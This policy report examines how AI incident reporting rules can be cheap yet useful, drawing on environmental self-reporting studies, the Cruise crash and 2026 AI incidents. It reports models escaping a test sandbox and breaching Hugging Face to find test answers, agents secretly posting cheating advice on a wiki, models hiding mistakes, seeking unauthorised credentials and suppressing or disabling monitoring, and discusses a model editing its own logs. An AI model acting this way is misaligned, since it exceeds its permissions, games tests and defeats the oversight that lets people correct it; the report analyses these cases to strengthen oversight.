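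The evidence from the key regions comes from few plants. There are only 190 monthly observations, which would be about seven plants if each had the average number. The satellite estimate is also uncertain, so there may have been a real fall of up to about 19% on the study's measure, though the plants reported a much larger one.

Karplus and colleagues think plants may have falsified their readings or left some out. In the key regions, plants' reported compliance improved substantially after gaps in the data that lasted 19 days on average. The researchers also suggest that plants may have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no sensors. In that case, every published reading could be correct, and the problem would be closer to a failure to measure emissions.

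Filing costs can't easily explain the difference between the two groups, because plants in both used the same kind of automatic sensors and uploaded the same kind of data. The groups differed mainly in the cost of meeting the limit, since many plants in the key regions probably needed new equipment or major operating changes. China's penalties added to the incentive to falsify data, because doing so had historically cost a plant less than exceeding the limit.

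Even so, many plants reported their own violations. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100% to about 50% after the change. If all the plants had been willing to falsify their data freely, they would presumably have reported higher compliance.

### Pollution on days when nobody is measuring

Saving money on measurement can make a record less accurate, as American air monitoring shows. The EPA requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit, but it lets many monitoring sites take measurements only one day in six. Daily monitoring costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for the less frequent schedule. The EPA publishes the monitoring dates in advance.

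Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7% when a county had recently come close to the limit, and almost zero when its air had been clean. Sites with daily monitoring had no gap, and the gap disappeared where the EPA retired a one-day-in-six monitor. Pollution followed a six-day cycle only where officials were measuring on that cycle, which is hard to explain innocently.

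Local governments may have contributed to the gap. If a county keeps exceeding the limit, they can lose federal money for roads, and local factories face stricter permits. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less. Gaps were also larger in places with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so may find it easier to cut production for a day.

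These monitors don't depend on companies' own reports, and nobody had to falsify a reading. Zou's results are evidence of what people do to avoid the consequences of breaking a limit, but they don't show that paperwork makes people dishonest. The EPA allowed the less frequent schedule partly because states worried about costs, so lightening the burden created the opportunity to game the measurements. Unpredictable dates would have made this harder, but would also have cost more to administer.

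Some air pollution monitors take fewer samples when the air is bad. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether gaps in monitoring coincided with local pollution alerts. A monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33% fewer samples on alert days. A test of more than 1,300 monitors across the country found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. If officials switched these monitors off on purpose, they avoided the worst readings by not collecting them.

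### Who confesses under the EPA's Audit Policy?

The EPA's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995 and took its present form in 2000, offers lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. A company has to meet these conditions:

- It found the violation through a systematic search, such as an environmental audit.
- The search was voluntary, so violations that turn up in legally required monitoring don't qualify.
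- It told the EPA within 21 days of discovering the violation, and before an inspection, lawsuit or tip-off would probably have revealed it.
- It corrects the violation, normally within 60 days, and takes steps to prevent another.
- It has not had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years, and the violation isn't part of a wider pattern at the company.
- The violation did not cause serious harm, create an imminent and substantial danger, or breach an existing order or settlement.
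- It cooperates with the EPA.

A company that meets every condition pays none of the punitive part of the fine. If it meets all of them except the systematic search, the EPA reduces the punitive part by 75%. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law, although it may waive small amounts. Without this rule, a company could postpone buying pollution controls, keep the savings and then report the violation.

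But recovering the savings also makes larger violations more expensive to disclose. Suppose a factory saved $100,000 by delaying the purchase of a filter, and the punitive fine would be $300,000. If the factory discloses the violation and the EPA waives the punitive part, it still pays $100,000. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of being caught and paying the full $400,000, its expected payment is $40,000. Disclosure is cheaper only if the chance of being caught is above 25%, and that ignores the cost of buying the filter sooner.

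Now suppose another factory forgot to send in a TRI form. The mistake saved only a few hours of staff time, so the EPA might not ask for any money if the factory disclosed it. With a possible fine of $30,000 and the same 10% chance of discovery, staying silent has an expected cost of $3,000. The factory would do better to disclose the mistake and file the form.

Together with the policy's exclusion of serious harm, this would help to explain why the disclosures that Pfaff and Sanchirico studied were mostly minor.

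Inspections seem to encourage disclosure. In their 2008 study *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. A recently inspected company may expect another inspection and decide that silence is riskier than it had thought. An inspection could also prompt managers to do their own audit, or inspectors could be choosing facilities with more violations to disclose.

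If inspections do cause companies to disclose more, lower penalties for companies that report their own violations will work better when officials also inspect companies that haven't reported any. California removed independent audits from SB 53 before it passed, so AI developers there will have less reason to fear that violations will be discovered. The yearly audits that begin in Illinois in 2028 could give developers more reason to fear discovery.

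## Have AI developers hidden incidents, and was the reporting burden the reason?

In 2026 AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their models escaped from tests, used other organisations' systems without permission or hid their own mistakes. They disclosed some within days and others only after months. At least one became public only because outsiders found it.

### The Hugging Face breach

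In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to a closed test environment. The models got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without help, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, and a spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

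That was quick, but staying silent would have been risky. The victim had already made the attack public, and its records might have led investigators to OpenAI. In the hypothetical severe incident in the second section, reporting becomes a better choice than silence once the chance of discovery passes 80%, and OpenAI may well have thought its own chance of discovery was that high. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the company handles incidents that nobody else has noticed.

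OpenAI's first account was also short. Arnold and Llerena listed questions it left open, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether the company had seen anything similar before. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, and published it on 26 August.

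### Did the law require a report?

California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force in July. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. That leaves the category for models that deceive their own developer, which has three parts. Arnold and Llerena take them in turn:

- **Deception to get around the developer's controls.** The models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which could count. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and the public accounts didn't establish whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
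- **Outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.** This part is arguably met. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on a set task, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it did not plan for an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking makes a catastrophe more possible, but so do most improvements in AI. A breach with limited financial losses and no injuries is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

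Since all three parts must hold at once, they conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. If it covered every safety test, developers could ignore most of what goes wrong before a model's release.

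According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials also decided that the breach fell below the reporting threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. By September he was saying that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original, broader draft.

In August, OpenAI also urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company that mainly wanted to avoid paperwork would be unlikely to ask for more of it. But a stronger law would also make OpenAI's competitors disclose their failures, so the request doesn't prove that OpenAI is candid.

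### The wiki incident

On 4 September, outside researchers and Reuters revealed an earlier incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI had given ordinary web searches to a group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to only read the internet, but they found a way to post on a little-used German wiki, where they exchanged answers and advice on cheating.

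A timeline by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz shows how the incident overlapped with the Hugging Face breach (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | OpenAI's agents first post on the wiki |
| 21–22 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network view the wiki, and the agents' activity dies out |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report on Hugging Face, without mentioning the wiki |
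| 31 August | OpenAI answers a letter from members of Congress, again without mentioning the wiki |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their findings |

OpenAI's request for a stronger California law became public on 25 August, six days before the company answered Congress and ten days before the wiki story.

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September and said that such cases needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity. The claim that it already knew rests on the visits from its network and on unnamed employees, who told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone,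 but by Nolan's account the employees were accusing executives, so the denial does not address part of the accusation.

The network visits and the employees' accounts together make it likely that somebody at OpenAI knew by late June, though the visits alone would be weak evidence. It is less certain how many senior people knew, and how early. If the company knew on 22 June, it kept quiet for 74 days.

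No American law required a report, but the EU's AI Act may have. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI, but it wouldn't say when. If OpenAI told the Commission before the researchers published, it was probably reporting only where it thought the law required it. If it told the Commission afterwards, the publicity may have prompted the report.

OpenAI said the wiki activity was a case of misalignment, meaning an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. It considered the activity similar to cases it had already disclosed, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. This explanation has some merit, given the gaps in the American and European rules. A company that sees many examples of a known problem could honestly decide that another one isn't worth disclosing.

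Mowshowitz, who calls the silence a cover-up, accepts that the wiki activity showed no abilities that later events didn't, but it did show that agents could behave this way while doing harmless work. After the Hugging Face breach, people could blame the hacking test, and knowing about the wiki incident would have weakened that excuse. Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI kept the incident out of an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The period METR examined began on 26 June, four days after the wiki activity died out. The timing looks suspicious, though OpenAI may have had another reason for choosing that date.

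One of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx, doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. Her claim is hard to assess. If OpenAI already knew about the wiki and ran the July test anyway, more knowledge inside the company wouldn't have prevented the breach. Publicity might have prevented it by forcing OpenAI to tighten its monitoring or by alerting companies like Hugging Face.

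OpenAI's answer to Congress is harder to defend than its earlier silence, which could reflect a reasonable disagreement with its critics about what deserves an announcement. Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked whether the company knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face one, and Ryan says it refused to answer their questions. If the people who prepared the answer knew about the wiki, they concealed something Congress had directly asked about, even if no reporting law applied.

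The effort of reporting can't explain that omission. OpenAI had just finished a technical report on a similar incident, and mentioning the wiki to Congress would have taken a paragraph. The risk of exposure is a better explanation, since several states were investigating the company by then. That explanation is weaker for June, when OpenAI was not yet facing such scrutiny. At that point, somebody may simply have underestimated the importance of what the agents had done.

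### Later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic

On 16 September, twelve days after the wiki story, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Its models had concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet and passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be isolated. The earliest incident dated from October 2025 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

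Eleven months passed between that first incident and its disclosure, but some of that delay may have been because OpenAI had not yet detected it. The company said it had lacked adequate security controls for catching such behaviour, and that its models had advanced faster than it expected.

OpenAI also probably did not have to report the incidents. The October incident happened before California's law took effect, and the law would have required reporting the later ones only if they demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, called the disclosures voluntary and said there was no industry-wide framework with explicit standards. OpenAI set its own deadlines for future disclosures at the same time.

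The wiki story probably affected the timing. Once outsiders have found one hidden incident, a company has to assume they are looking for others. On 6 September Mowshowitz had urged OpenAI to disclose anything else it knew, and threatened much harsher criticism if journalists or researchers found more. In terms of the inequality, both the probability of discovery and the harm to the company from being caught had risen.

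In another disclosure in early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). This resembles the invented case of edited logs in the first section. Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so the public announcement doesn't show whether OpenAI also filed one.

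On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official there said its systems were not compromised. The next day Anthropic published a report on several incidents without naming the systems involved, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Anthropic disclosed the May application about five months after it was submitted, but it may have found the application only in a later review, so the delay alone isn't evidence of concealment.

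### Cruise and the missing sentence

The cases so far involve weak or uncertain duties to report, but Cruise, a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, had a firm duty to report a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

A federal order required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Cruise filed a report but did not mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although employees already knew. California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and it paid a criminal fine. It also paid a civil penalty to the road safety regulator.

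Paperwork was not the problem at Cruise, which had already filed a report and could have added the missing fact in one more sentence. That fact was also the most damaging one for a company whose business depended on public trust and government permits. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and misjudgement more than a plan to deceive, and found that staff had tried to show officials a video of the whole crash.

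### What happened to the companies that disclosed

A series of official demands followed OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. On 3 August, 15 states told the company to preserve evidence, not to punish whistleblowers, and to stop the kind of test that had led to the breach until it could show that it could run such tests safely, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The last demand is what this report calls a triggered cost, and it could be a large one for a company that has to test its models before releasing them.

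The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened an investigation in September and had served its own subpoena by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had begun an investigation in the summer. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In each subpoena, which ran to more than 50 pages, the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Answering such a subpoena takes far more work than writing the short incident report that California requires.

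The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors before a stock market listing (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public and developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up the profits from them, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

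The complaint says OpenAI officials told the state that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but orders to change its practices and surrender profits are probably the greater threat.

Bonta's suit also uses OpenAI's openness against it, citing both the company's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and a research report, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that anything its client publishes about its failures may end up in a complaint.

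Some of these consequences would have followed however the incidents came to light, so they should not all be treated as punishment for disclosure. Hugging Face had announced the attack before OpenAI did, and officials had good reason to investigate a company whose models had broken into another company's servers. California is suing over OpenAI's safety practices and allegedly deceptive statements, and the FTC's investigation began months before Anthropic reported the visa applications.

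Still, the companies that disclosed have attracted the most scrutiny. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed their models escaping containment, according to KQED. In October the FTC subpoenaed those two first, although it planned to send demands to others. So far, AI developers have had little reason to expect the leniency that Toffel and Short found among environmental regulators.

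### Did the reaction make developers less open?

Official pressure does not appear to have silenced developers, who continued to disclose incidents publicly after August. OpenAI disclosed the six incidents six weeks after the states' letter, and the disabled monitoring while California was investigating the company. Anthropic reported the visa applications about a week after the FTC said it was investigating Anthropic.

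There is better evidence that OpenAI was guarded with investigators. California, which is suing the company, says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office, published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. No court has ruled on the allegation.

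If California is right, the company was more open in its own publications than under subpoena. A company worried about legal exposure might act this way, because it controls what goes into a blog post but not what prosecutors ask for, and they can use its answers in court. The difference could also reflect ordinary caution by lawyers, who usually advise clients to give an opponent no more than the law requires.

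The wiki silence began in June and the states didn't write until August, so the pressure can't have started the silence, though it may have prolonged it. OpenAI gave Congress an incomplete answer four weeks after the states' letter and one week after Alabama's subpoena, when admitting to an earlier incident would have been especially awkward. The timing is consistent with pressure being the reason, but nobody involved has said that it was.

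Other developers are harder to judge. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers had revealed no similar failures. They may have had none, failed to notice them, or kept quiet after seeing what happened to OpenAI. OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, which makes it less likely that the others had no incidents, though OpenAI has an interest in saying so.

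After Anthropic's report, a presidential task force announced that AI companies must notify the government of such incidents and remedy them. According to Aydogan, the task force named no penalties for companies that don't. Without penalties, a company that fears exposure has little new reason to report, unless it also fears angering the administration.

### Was paperwork the reason?

The effort of reporting is not a good explanation for silence in any of these cases. OpenAI and Cruise were already writing documents in which the missing facts belonged, so including them would have taken minutes. Fear of the consequences of disclosure explains both omissions much better. For the six incidents disclosed in September, poor detection and the lack of an agreed standard are at least as plausible an explanation as fear.

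The AI cases are also a poor test of whether heavy reporting rules cause concealment, because in most of them no rule clearly applied. American law did not require OpenAI to report the wiki, and it kept quiet. A clear duty might have led it to report sooner, or to argue about definitions instead. Cruise had a clear duty and filed on time, but its report was incomplete.

Filing cost could still become important if lawmakers respond by making developers report far more incidents. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Many may be trivial or repeat the same behaviour. If one developer had to file a full report on each of 20,000 incidents, at the $42,000 estimated in the first section, the total would be $840 million, more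 than the annual revenue of the smallest large frontier developers. At half an hour per report, the same 20,000 incidents would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people.

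## How can an AI incident report be made cheap to file and still useful?

Developers have too many incidents to write a full report on each one. According to Mills, tens of thousands were already under investigation in September 2026, including escapes from test environments, takeovers of websites, message boards that models had set up for themselves, and attempts to get around monitoring. Some of the attempts failed, some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known real-world harm.

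The number of incidents is high partly because developers run so many tests. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, a company that did 200,000 similar runs would have 3,000 attempts to report.

But a rule that covers only deaths and billion-dollar losses would miss too much. In September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website. Neither case comes close to the harm thresholds in the state laws. Officials should probably hear about such cases within days, but they don't need a long report on each failed escape attempt when there are thousands of them.

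### Triggers that don't wait for the investigation

Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws may force a company to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the incident is reportable. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff likewise sort and investigate a possible incident, and they analyse whether it meets the legal criteria as part of the response. A company could follow this procedure honestly and still report late if engineers spend weeks looking for the cause before anyone considers whether the incident is reportable.

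The alternative is a trigger that an engineer can check against the logs on the first day. Two possible examples are:

- A model acted on an outside organisation's computers in a way its developer had not authorised.
- A model disabled, altered or evaded a monitoring tool.

The Hugging Face breach, the wiki posts and the visa applications would probably all have met the first test. The invented case from the first section, in which a model edited its logs, would have met the second as soon as the engineer found the edits, and nobody would have had to decide whether the model had "deceived" anyone.

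Triggers like these also catch trivial events, such as a coding agent switching off a monitor because an engineer gave it a vague instruction. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that broad requirements would burden developers and yield little useful information. He would limit reporting to critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favoured starting with a clearly defined set of harms and revising it later.

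Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can cover many kinds of event if a report takes little work, and that lawmakers can keep narrow definitions for reports that demand more. For the easier reports, Arnold and Llerena would include any event that is unexpected or reveals advanced abilities in fields like biology or hacking, and any failure of safety or security.

"Unexpected" is a weak trigger by itself because the company decides what it expected. According to The Next Web, OpenAI treated the wiki activity as something like a research finding and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. A company that has seen its agents pass notes in ten places may not consider an eleventh unexpected. It seems better to base the requirement to send a notice on observable facts, and to consider novelty when deciding how much more the company has to write.

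Tests need a separate rule. If a developer tests whether a model will try to escape, and the model tries but fails, the developer can include the attempt in a total. If the model gets out and reaches somebody else's computers, the developer should report it like any other incident, whatever the purpose of the test.

### A short notice first

A developer that can send a brief notice first doesn't have to choose between reporting on time and getting the facts right. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a fast, full report would get in the way of containing the damage, the developer could give simple notice of the incident and follow up once it was over or when officials asked. A system like this could have helped the Canadian clinicians who couldn't confirm a diagnosis before the end of a shift.

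OpenAI did something similar, without any rule, after the Hugging Face breach, with a short announcement first and a technical report 36 days later.

The notice should contain what officials need to decide whether they must act that day. The four facts California requires don't include whether the harm is continuing or who else is at risk. The notice should cover both, along with some of the questions Arnold and Llerena raised after the breach, such as how the company detected the problem. An engineer could answer most of these in half an hour, and "we don't know yet" would be an acceptable answer.

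Some early notices will be wrong, and others may say very little because a lawyer worries that a hasty sentence will reappear in a lawsuit. The company may also never send the follow-up report. A fixed deadline would help, perhaps 30 days after the notice, as would letting companies withdraw a notice if the event turns out to be harmless. Companies would have to write twice about their worst incidents, but the extra work is worth it if the alternative is silence until the investigation ends.

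### Sorting incidents by severity

Most of the time saved comes from reporting less serious incidents in less detail. If a developer flags 20,000 episodes in a year and spends four hours reporting each one, the reports take 80,000 hours, or full-time work for about 40 people. It could instead write full reports only on the 20 most serious, send short notices about another 980, and let software record the rest.

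| Type of report | Episodes | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 20 | 40 hours | 800 |
| Short notice | 980 | 30 minutes | 490 |
| Automatic log entry | 19,000 | 1 minute | 317 |
| All | 20,000 | | about 1,600 |

These figures are invented, but the time saved doesn't depend much on the details. Total time falls by 98%, to less than one person's working year. Half of what remains goes to the 20 most important cases, each of which gets ten times as much time as before.

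The table leaves out the time needed for sorting. Spending five minutes sorting each episode would add nearly 1,700 hours, more than all the reporting combined. Software would have to do most of the sorting, with people checking doubtful cases, and it will make mistakes. If it wrongly put a tenth of the 1,000 more serious episodes in the bottom group, those 100 would be hard to find among some 19,000 minor ones.

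Developers also have a reason to put incidents in a lower tier, since a short notice takes 39.5 fewer hours than a full report and may spare them a lot of embarrassment. Tiers should therefore depend on facts that someone else could check, such as whether the model reached an outside system, whether it obtained personal data, and how long it ran before anyone stopped it.

Harm alone is a poor guide to severity. The wiki posts did little damage but mattered for the behaviour they revealed. The first case of a new behaviour can deserve a full report even if it hurt nobody, while the hundredth may need only a line in a table. Arnold and Llerena add that whole categories of incident may become less important to report once officials understand them. They want agencies to be able to adjust the categories by regulation, since legislatures are unlikely to keep up.

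Some proposals would require reports only for the most serious incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, suggested mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. This keeps the legal burden small. But reporting the Hugging Face breach might well have been voluntary under such a scheme, and a company that volunteers bad news exposes itself to harm that its competitors can avoid by staying silent.

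Health care offers some evidence against relying on voluntary reporting. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in health care had left incidents unreported and produced data that nobody could compare. Its *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which predates the state laws, recommends mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports for incidents outside the mandate, and an easy way for the public to report. For frontier developers, a compulsory near-miss notice that takes half an hour to complete seems more promising than a voluntary report of any length.

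Voluntary and public channels matter more for incidents that no frontier developer can see. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If somebody released such a worm, the company that made the model might have no logs of it, but the victims would have something to report. They can already do so in California, where the state's portal accepts confidential reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

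### OpenAI's three tracks

OpenAI introduced its own sorting system on 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks, which Fried and Sabin describe:

- "Ready for disclosure" cases become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
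- Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. They are generally complex and involve other organisations.

OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and that it favours disclosure when it isn't sure how much a case matters. Employees who think the company should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule them.

The tracks sort cases by how much work remains, which is a sensible way to limit the work of filing and keeps simple cases from waiting behind difficult ones. But the cases most likely to affect outsiders, where a delay can do the most harm, fall on the track with no fixed target. Promising an early notice would solve much of this problem, but OpenAI has said only that it may publish one. Legal, security and responsible-disclosure obligations can also delay the details.

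Twelve business days is at least 16 calendar days. That is reasonable for a public account of an odd training run, but it is longer than any of the state deadlines for telling officials about a critical safety incident, so the framework can't replace those deadlines. The framework's targets are also voluntary.

The speed of the tracks matters less if a company is slow to notice an incident. OpenAI said it had observed the six cases it published that day within the previous six months, but the earliest dated from October 2025, so the company seems to have taken at least five months to notice that one. A six-day target would have shortened the total delay only slightly.

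The appeal would be a better safeguard if it went to someone outside the company instead of to senior leadership. If executives did press employees to keep quiet about the wiki, as some told Reuters, an appeal to leadership would have gone to those executives or their colleagues.

### Summaries of minor incidents

For the 19,000 minor episodes in the example, officials could receive a quarterly table. California already has a suitable schedule, under which large developers normally send quarterly summaries of their internal risk assessments. Arnold and Llerena note that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and others have argued that regular reporting saves time and removes the incentive to rush an assessment before a release.

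A summary can also be more informative than separate reports if it includes the number of runs. Without that number, a rise from 150 escapes one quarter to 300 the next may mean that a developer's models have become more dangerous, or that it ran twice as many tests. Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation more because the government counts accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. The nearest equivalent for AI might be escapes per 10,000 runs of the same kind of test.

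Summaries can conceal harm, however, as they did with medical devices. For about two decades, the FDA let some manufacturers send periodic summaries of problems it considered well understood, instead of reporting each event separately. These went into an internal database that doctors and patients couldn't search. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that this database contained thousands of surgical stapler malfunctions, while the public one contained very few, so a surgeon who looked up a stapler before an operation would have found a reassuring record. The FDA ended the programme a few months later and released the old data.

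A type of problem can be "well understood" even if nobody knows how often it happens or which models it affects. The rationale for the exemption was that another report of a jam adds little if everyone knows that the device sometimes jams. In AI, "attempted sandbox escape" could be a familiar category for years while the attempts grew more skilful and more of them succeeded.

The FDA still accepts summaries under a newer programme, which lets manufacturers combine reports of certain malfunctions. The summaries go into the public database, and deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports. An AI version could adopt both rules and also return to individual reports for any category whose rate jumps. Officials could also read a random sample of the underlying entries. If 1% of the 19,000 episodes were actually serious, a sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least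 one.

### Filling in the form from the logs

Developers can realistically report a minor episode in one minute only if software fills in the form, as the Boston hospitals' tool did for side effects. CSET also recommends exploring automated collection. A developer's systems already record much of what a report needs, such as the time, the model version and the commands the model ran.

Logs do not always give a complete record of an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on the input of 23 experts to work out what a security report about an AI agent should contain. An ordinary AI error may involve one question and one bad answer, but an agent can take hundreds of steps, use other software, save notes to its memory and hand work to other agents. Investigators need the whole sequence to explain how it went wrong. If the clocks on the machines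 involved disagree, even the order of events is hard to establish.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be logged and the logs kept for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which details to record about an agent's tools, memory or delegated tasks, and that six months may be too short to recognise an attack planted gradually. If OpenAI had kept its logs of the October 2025 incident for only six months, they would have been gone by April, five months before the company published its account.

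More detailed logs cost more to store and contain more private information. Reports drawn from them could leak personal data or trade secrets, and the experts worried that attackers would target the reporting system itself. A central file of methods that models have used to defeat their controls would be valuable to attackers. Forms should therefore contain only a brief extract, and the developer should keep the full log in case officials ask for it.

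Automatic forms have another weakness when they're used for AI incidents. Unlike a drug, which can't alter hospital records, a model with enough access can change its own logs. In the invented weekend case, a form filled in from the altered entries would have shown nothing unusual over the two days. Only logs that the model can't write to are reliable enough, and someone still has to investigate gaps.

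### One form for several authorities

A developer shouldn't have to describe the same incident in different words for three states and the EU. CSET proposes a central set of minimum fields that individual agencies can extend. The OECD published one possible set in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). Its 29 criteria cover matters such as the system, the harm and the people affected, and only a few are mandatory.

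The paperwork saved would be modest, because a large developer will file few full reports in a year. The people reading the reports would benefit more. If New York and California recorded the same event under different headings, nobody could reliably count the events. CSET found that inconsistent data had this effect in health care.

A company could handle the different deadlines by sending everyone the short notice in time for the earliest one. The different readers are a harder problem. California's reports go to an emergency office, while Illinois's also go to the Attorney General. A company that files a single form will write it for the reader it fears most, so California could get a more guarded report than it does now.

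States could also lose access to reports. The California statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, can treat a federal rule as equivalent even if that rule doesn't require reports to be sent to California. A developer could comply with state law by reporting only to the federal government. This would be efficient if federal officials passed the reports on, but otherwise the state would be less informed. Arnold and Llerena stress that most of the work is done once a report has been written, so officials who don't share it waste most of its value.

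### Too many reports

Making reports easy to file risks producing many uninformative ones, a problem American drug trials have had for years. Companies that test new drugs must quickly tell the FDA about serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused. In 2010 the FDA tightened its rules to discourage reports with no real evidence that the drug was responsible. Even so, Jarow, Casak and colleagues (2016) reviewed reports from cancer trials and published their finding as *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative*.

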